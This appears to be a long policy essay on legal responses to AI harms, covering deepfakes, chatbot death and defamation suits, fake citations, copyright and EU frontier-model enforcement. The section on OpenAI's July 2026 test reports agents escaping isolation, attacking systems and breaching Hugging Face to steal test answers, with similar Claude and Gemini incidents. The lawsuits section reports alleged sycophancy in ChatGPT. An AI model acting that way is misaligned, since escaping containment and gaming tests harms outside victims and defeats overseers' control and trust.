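Pressure from payment companies can sometimes get deepfake models removed faster than courts can. In May 2025, such pressure led Civitai to ban models altered to depict real people. Civitai was one of two sites where Hawkins and colleagues had found tens of thousands of these models. The ban removed a huge collection in days, without a trial. But users had saved copies, and within two months they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, which removed them after journalists asked about them. The models are probably harder to find now.

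App stores have enforced their own rules loosely. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could digitally undress people. The companies removed dozens of them, but only after outsiders pointed them out.

Regulators have sometimes found it easier to punish nudify sites for breaking other rules than for making deepfakes. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for failing to check its users' ages. The fine was small, but the company had already blocked British visitors, so people in Britain can't reach the site unless they know how to disguise their location.

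No study like the one on stem cell funding seems to have estimated how many sexual deepfakes people would have made without these laws. Traffic figures don't show the laws' effect either. In mid-2025 the news site Indicator, where Mantzarlis works, counted 85 nudify sites with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. In October 2026 only ten sites had more than twice as many visits. One visitor can make several visits, so these figures don't prove growth, but they give no sign that the business is collapsing.

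### Europe's ban on the tools

The EU's new ban targets tools that make sexual deepfakes, so that victims don't have to pursue each image separately. The *AI Act*, which the EU amended in July 2026, now forbids companies to offer AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and victims can go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

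Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban also applies to general chatbots such as Grok, unless they have adequate safeguards against this use. This is an improvement on a rule that covers only apps advertised for undressing people. When Britain announced its own ban on nudification tools, Burton noted doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* about whether it would cover systems with many uses.

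On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still available in Germany and Italy, and the tenth, which was under Estonian law, appeared to be down (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has consented. Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None refused the picture, eight started undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

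Grüne (2026), a statement by Austria's Green party, concludes that none of the sites has effective safeguards. That is probably right, but the test can't prove it, because the person in the picture didn't exist and so nobody's consent was missing. Testing with a photo of a real person could break the law, and Mantzarlis suggests a legal exemption that would let researchers use pictures donated for the purpose.

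It is also much too early to call the ban a failure, because it has applied for only a few days and the Commission's guidelines are still a draft. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and they are not equally ready. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, Ireland's AI office is five months old, and Austria has not named an authority, according to the Greens. The Greens' Lena Schilling, a victim of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

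The companies that supply services to these sites may be easier to reach than the sites' owners. The sites in Mantzarlis's study rely on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and one platform was advertising on Meta. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify apps off their services. Shultz and colleagues would go further by legally requiring payment firms, hosts and the companies that register web addresses to check whom they serve. This could cut off a site whose owner is anonymous or abroad. It could also lead cautious firms to drop lawful customers, as payment companies have sometimes done with sex workers and adult sites.

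### Images made at home

A person with a good home computer can download an open-weight image model, alter it to depict a neighbour and make pictures offline, without using a website, a payment card or an app store. No company sees the request, so none can refuse or report it, and the neighbour has no way of knowing about the pictures.

British and South Korean law make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake even if the maker never shares it, but police will usually learn of it only if the maker shares it, boasts about it or is investigated for something else. Police learned of Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin man charged with using Stable Diffusion to make abuse images, because Instagram reported his account for distributing them, and he might never have been caught if he had kept them on his laptop.

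To divide responsibility fairly, the EU ban makes anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model responsible for the altered version, so the original developer doesn't have to answer for every misuse. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, had warned that holding developers responsible for all misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few big companies. But the person who altered the model is often anonymous, and the law gives officials no new way to identify them.

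Commercial sites also use open models. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudify sites send photos to a model they label as Qwen. Qwen is an open-weight model, so its Chinese developer, Alibaba, can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

A criminal ban on sharing sexual deepfakes can help people even if nobody can enforce a ban on making them. Most of the humiliation comes when classmates, colleagues or strangers see the picture, so a maker who is afraid to share it does much less harm.

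### Political deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a clone of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Musk reposted it, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws, and Kohls sued.

The first law, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly spreading "materially deceptive" election content, such as a fake video of a candidate, in the 120 days before an election. Anyone who received the content could sue. Parody was legal only if it carried a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video. Kohls said a label that size would have filled his whole screen. The second law, AB 2655, made large platforms block or label such content.

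In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and in August 2025 he struck down both that law and AB 2655. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Mendez accepted that California has a strong interest in honest elections, but a state that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available. He thought California could have relied on fact-checking, replies from the candidates and existing defamation law.

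The danger he saw is real, because officials or political opponents would decide which videos were deceptive mid-campaign, when a false accusation could do the most damage. Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. A broad ban could have prohibited many of those uses too.

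Other democracies allow stricter rules. South Korea, for example, bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. American authorities can also use older laws when a fake does more than express an opinion. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from. A jury later acquitted him of the state criminal charges.

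American courts can more easily accept laws against sexual deepfakes than laws against political ones. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, partly because such pictures concern private life and add almost nothing to public debate. Corrections and labels also help less against sexual deepfakes, because a fake nude humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. A candidate can answer a fake speech by publishing the real one, and a clear label removes most of the deception.

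This argument is incomplete because a fake intimate picture, unlike a real one, reveals no private facts about the victim's body. The Supreme Court has also held that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it is false. The Take It Down Act tries to avoid constitutional problems by exempting matters of public concern from its offence for adult deepfakes, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the Act.

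Bans on tools are more vulnerable in court. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. Masnick condemns the apps but thinks the law is "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. A state could avoid much of the problem by limiting its law to realistic sexual images made of identifiable people without their consent.

The removal duty could also affect political speech. The Take It Down Act has no specific penalty for false requests, and a platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete a lawful picture. Political satire that is removed for the last two days of a campaign loses most of its value. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online, though he was probably half joking.

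Sexual and political deepfakes overlap when the target is a woman in politics. In a survey by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, 22% of women in politics who had suffered digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether. Sexual deepfakes can therefore affect who stands for election. A legislature can ban them without requiring officials to judge whether a political claim is true.

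## What have lawsuits done about other harms from generative AI?

Victims of deepfakes often can't find out who made them, but people harmed by a chatbot usually know which company runs it, and they have sued over deaths and false accusations. Authors have sued over copied books, and judges have fined lawyers for filing citations that a chatbot invented. The biggest result so far is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The families suing OpenAI over deaths were still waiting for a decision in December 2026.

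### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death.

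The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the case, as it had barred similar claims against the makers of films and games. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the main claims on that ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, Legal Newsline reported. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

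This ruling did not settle whether chatbots have free speech protection, though people sometimes cite it as holding that they have none. Conway said she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the Free Speech Center. She also allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, not the ideas in the conversations.

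FIRE, a free speech group, complains in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway did "only a cursory analysis". The criticism is fair, because a judge who accepts that users have a right to receive a chatbot's words will eventually have to explain how a company can owe damages for sending them. But a company can add an age check without suppressing anyone's ideas, so the design claims might survive even if the output is speech.

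No higher court has reviewed the ruling. A defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal at that stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, about 15 months after Garcia sued. They did not publish the terms.

### What the families have to prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages but no one intervened.

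The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This is one of two ways to prove that a design is defective in California. The other is to show that its risks outweigh its benefits, usually by pointing to a safer alternative. A good candidate is the technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material, which the Raines say OpenAI already had and chose not to use for conversations about self-harm, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

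A family can also claim that the company failed to warn of a danger. The family must then show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that its warnings were inadequate, and that a better warning would have made a difference. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, make both kinds of claim about GPT-4o, the model he used.

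Causation is harder to prove. A plaintiff must usually show that the defect was a substantial factor in the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death, but they have made exceptions, for example when the carelessness caused the victim's mental illness.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. It said he had shown serious risk factors for years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had found information about suicide elsewhere and had broken its terms of use by discussing the subject.

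The 100 referrals may help OpenAI less than it hopes. They show that OpenAI warned him, but they also suggest that the software detected danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued. OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors is stronger, because the family has to show that the chatbot made a difference to someone who was already in danger.

Statistics can't easily show whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, so a list of users who died is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to their deaths. But the families have a nearly complete record of what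 the chatbot wrote to the victim and when, which most plaintiffs lack.

In February 2026 a judge put these cases under common management in San Francisco (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). There are twelve (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The lawyers' request described eight cases, five of them about the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Families have kept joining the litigation. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, describes a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died.

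Some plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against other people. In April 2026 a federal judge let a case over a murder-suicide continue alongside the state cases, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI is likely to argue in such cases that it could not have known what the user would do, as it has argued over the Florida State University shooting.

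Courts can move much faster when someone asks for a court order instead of money. That same month, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Her lawyer said a judge took less than one business day to order the company to keep it blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This worked because she knew who was threatening her and OpenAI could block his access, whereas Adam Raine's parents learned about his conversations only after he died.

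### The states' shortcut

State attorneys general can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by suing under consumer protection laws. These laws forbid companies to mislead customers, and a state generally doesn't have to prove that the deception killed or injured any particular person.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested that other states could adapt Kentucky's arguments to their own laws. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it named Altman personally. Florida claims that OpenAI and Altman concealed serious risks and suppressed their own staff's safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

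Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the maximum would be $1 billion. Florida also brings claims such as negligence and strict liability, which again raise the problem of proving causation.

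On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the lawsuits share the same lawyers and much of the same text. All the states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. They are following the successful example of claims against Meta over children's safety, which Meta had just agreed to settle for $18 billion, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

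OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants states to make policy for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. That is reasonable as policy, but it's no defence to a charge of misleading customers. OpenAI may have a better defence if its statements about safety were too vague to be false.

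Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This would limit research through a lawsuit about advertising and child safety. The request seems unlikely to succeed, because a judge would have to find a connection between misleading claims about a chatbot and how the company trains later models.

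### What changed in the products

Both companies changed their products long before any court reached a verdict.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character Technologies | Announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Character Technologies | Introduced a more restricted model for teenagers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Introduced parental controls |
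| November 2025 | Character Technologies | Stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Began estimating users' ages to apply teenage protections |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits helped, but doesn't prove it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls about five weeks later. It may have been working on some of these changes already. When Character Technologies announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

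The lawsuits prompted some of the news reports, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But bad publicity seems to have led to changes within weeks, while the Raines were still waiting for a trial after 15 months. Nobody seems to have measured whether the changes prevented any deaths.

### False accusations

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in June 2023. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, he argued that OpenAI had published false statements about a case that did not exist. He lost in May 2025.

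The judge, Tracie Cason, gave three reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, and found out within an hour and a half that this summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The second was that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. The company did not know that this output would be false, and the judge accepted that it led the industry in reducing such errors and warned users about them. The third was that Walters could not recover damages, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI.

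The result seems right, since the only person who read the accusation did not believe it, but the reasoning about warnings is more worrying. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this type of lawsuit is "moot". A newspaper could hardly escape a libel suit by printing "may contain errors" on every page, and a general warning doesn't help readers work out which sentence is false. AEI, a conservative think tank, likes the incentives the ruling creates for companies to reduce errors and warn about them, and for journalists to check what a chatbot tells them.

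Walters's case was unusually weak, and the decision of one Georgia trial judge doesn't bind other courts. Later plaintiffs have had varied results:

- Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed him up with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. In October 2024 a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration.
- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 over a false claim that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. Starbuck then sued Google that October.
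- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. Google's AI summary had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, which says that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

Starbuck's case against Google and Wolf River's were both undecided at the end of 2025, and no American court had yet awarded damages for a chatbot's false statement. Wolf River's case could be a much better test than Walters's, because the company's customers apparently believed the accusation and the loss from a cancelled contract can be measured in money.

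Complaints seem to have led OpenAI to block certain names in ChatGPT, which is a clumsy remedy. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT would break off a conversation when it was about to produce one of these names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been in prison. Blocking a name stops true statements about the person as well as false ones, and it does nothing for people who never find out what a chatbot has told others about them.

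### Invented citations

Lawyers should be easy to deter from filing fake citations. The opposing side can look up each case, the lawyer's name is on the document, and the judge can impose a penalty without a separate lawsuit.

In the first famous example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over a knee injury cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. A judge in New York fined them $5,000 in June 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled expecting the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, and called that hope naive.

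Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It listed 212 cases on July 16, 2025, according to *AI Hallucination Cases* (Jones, 2025). By June 2026 it had about 1,600 from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). On October 12 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal AI.

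The total therefore grew tenfold in 15 months, but new cases are no longer multiplying as they were in 2025. The total rose by roughly 125 cases a month up to June 2026 and by roughly 145 a month afterwards.

These numbers can't show whether lawyers have become more careless, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose 200 out of 100,000 such filings contained a fake citation one year, and 2,000 out of two million did the next. The count would rise tenfold even though the error rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. Judges and opponents also look harder for fakes than they did in 2023, which raises the count even if nothing else changes.

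Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database also misses many fake citations. With a few exceptions, it includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and Charlotin says the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. Volunteers report many of the cases, so countries where people know about the database may be overrepresented.

Even so, more than 2,000 cases is a lot for a mistake that people can avoid by looking up the citation. One explanation is that the penalties are too small. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $300. If there is a 5% chance that the brief contains a fake and a 50% chance that someone notices it, a $5,000 fine costs a lawyer who doesn't check $125 on average. The total penalty, including embarrassment and lost clients, would have to exceed $12,000 to make checking worthwhile.

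In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over citations invented by AI, because fines and embarrassment were evidently not stopping lawyers from filing them. One state has changed its court rules to require anyone who files a document to verify that the authorities it cites exist, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

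But many of these people probably never made the calculation, because they trusted the tool, and a penalty doesn't deter people who don't know they are doing anything wrong. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study which found that even specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before they answer, produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. Many others in the database are people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*.

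The companies that make the chatbots don't pay the fines for fake citations, so they have little reason to fix the problem. The opposing side pays to search for cases that don't exist, and the court loses time. Courts could probably help more by checking every citation against a legal database when a document arrives, since the check is cheap and works whether or not the author knew a case was fake.

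### $1.5 billion for pirated books

In August 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that companies could train AI on books they had bought, but not on pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Alsup then let the three authors represent other copyright owners, and Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025.

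The final list had 482,460 works, so $1.5 billion comes to about $3,000 per work before fees. American copyright law explains why Anthropic would pay so much. An owner who registered a work in time doesn't have to prove that the copying reduced sales, and can instead claim an amount set by law, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For the whole list, that is about $360 million to $72 billion, so even a company that was fairly confident of winning would hesitate to go to trial.

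In July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to the authors' class action settlement with Anthropic, about 23 months after they sued (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, an unusually high rate for a class action. Publishers often take half of the payment for a book. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027 and that appeals could delay some of the money.

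The settlement left open whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful, because a settlement creates no precedent. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling. The copyright owners gave up only their claims about past copying for training. They can still sue over what Claude produces, or over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

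The next important decision may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. They include suits filed in late 2023 by the New York Times and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation. OpenAI argues that its models learn from books and articles without reproducing them, while publishers say the company copied their work to build a competing product. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule without a trial, and he has since accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

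Buying one copy of every book on the list at $20 each would have cost Anthropic about $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement, so other companies now have a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them. But if Alsup was right about training, an author may get only the royalty on one copy when a company buys their book. Two publishers and a group of authors have since filed three suits over allegedly pirated books used to train Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

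### Why the authors got paid

| Harm | How people detect it | What they must prove | Who pays | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Relatives read the conversations, often too late | That a defect or missing warning contributed to the death | A known company | Possibly millions per death, but hard to predict |
| False statements | Someone happens to tell the victim | That readers believed it, that the company was at fault, and usually that it caused a loss | A known company | Usually small, unless a business loses customers |
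| Invented citations | The judge or the other side looks them up | That the case doesn't exist | The person who filed the document | Often a few thousand dollars |
| Pirated books | Lawyers obtain the company's download records | That the company copied a registered work without permission | A known company | $750 to $150,000 per work |

All four harms have an identifiable defendant, so having one can't explain the differences. Ease of detection doesn't explain them either, since fake citations are the easiest to detect and people keep filing them.

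The best explanation is what the plaintiff has to prove. The authors didn't need to show that Anthropic's copying had harmed them, so hundreds of thousands of simple claims added up to a sum the company couldn't ignore. Walters had to prove fault and lost, and the Raines have to prove why their son died. Invented citations are just as easy to prove as pirated books, but courts fine users instead of AI companies, and the fines are small.

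If that is right, the states have a better chance than the families of winning a very large payment from OpenAI, because they can ask for a fixed penalty per violation without proving what caused any one death. But most of that money would probably go to the states, not the families.

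## Can regulation prevent severe or irreversible harm from AI?

Money could compensate the writers whose books Anthropic pirated, but it could not compensate the victims of an epidemic, and a company that helped cause one might be unable to pay damages anyway. The law has to prevent harms like these by requiring tests and safeguards or by keeping a dangerous model off the market. The European Union gained powers of this kind over the most capable models on August 2, 2026, and an experiment that went wrong at OpenAI the month before may become their first real test.

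### The agents that left a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger internal research model could hack. Both ran as agents, so they could carry out many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had cut their environment off from the internet and disabled some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do.

According to OpenAI, the agents got around the controls that isolated them, attacked the company's own research systems and broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to do this, and Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that they were stealing the answers to the test.

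Newspapers called the agents "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagrees: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The distinction could matter in court, because a company that set the goal and turned off the safeguards can't easily blame the software.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said the model was its own. The known damage was modest. The agents had breached some of Hugging Face's systems, which the two companies then cleaned up together, and had used other organisations' exposed login details.

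There had been warnings before the attack. In May, OpenAI's agents had unexpectedly started using an internal system to send each other messages, and in early July the agents had caused an outage. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not used them where the most dangerous work was going on.

Other companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had guessed passwords and entered the systems of three real companies, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

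Ordinary liability could deal with the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim knows who did it and OpenAI can afford to pay. It would work much less well if agents escaped from a similar test and shut down a hospital's equipment.

### What Europe requires of the most capable models

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models above the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, but the Commission can add a smaller model that is just as capable. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the developer four main duties:

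- Test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model.
- Report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks.

Developers of open-weight models have to meet these duties too, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It's hard to see what the last duty can achieve once anyone can download the weights.

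A developer has to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, but doesn't need its permission to release it. Most developers show that they comply by following a code of practice. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

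The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone who ignored them. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to fix problems. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is worded as a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine.

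The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and to share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response before deciding. The EU's highest court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These steps protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but also mean that a fine will usually come long after the conduct it punishes.

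The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants. These rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the duties for frontier models, although developers have until August 2027 to make models they launched before August 2025 comply.

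### The first case

The Commission seemed confident in public. On September 11 a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Its actions have been slower. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers eventually received one. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the hacks, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission has been asking developers how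 they contain their models, whether they let outsiders test them and how they monitor their use.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

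The companies' best defence is probably the Act's research exemption, since the agents escaped during tests. But the duty to reduce risks mentions risks from "the development" of a model. The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties begin when a developer starts the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

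The Commission might have an easier case over an accident in May, when OpenAI's models got out of another test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. If OpenAI had reported the accident, European officials could have questioned the company about containment two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report gives regulators a chance to prevent further accidents only if companies comply with it.

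By the time the Commission opens a case, at least five months will probably have passed since the attack. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could demand, and suggested that they might cut a model off from the internet until its developer had fixed the problem. An order like that could prevent an accident if it came early enough. In this case, OpenAI ended live internet access in its frontier training before the regulator acted.

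### Is 3% enough?

An AI company with a turnover of $50 billion a year could be fined at most $1.5 billion. Amodei has put the possible damage from an AI disaster in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If the damage were $300 billion, the fine would be 0.5% of that.

A $1.5 billion fine is far too low for a disaster that causes $300 billion in damage. If the annual chance of the disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected damage would be $300 million a year, but the expected fine would be only $1.5 million. A company that considered only the fine would have little reason to spend more than that each year on prevention.

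But the Commission can fine a company for skipping a test or hiding an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. To deter violations, the expected fine has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule, but it doesn't have to match the damage. Suppose that proper containment costs $100 million a year and the fine for neglecting it is $1.5 billion. If a violator has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $300 million, so complying is cheaper. If the chance is only 5%, the expected fine is $75 million, which is less than the cost of containment.

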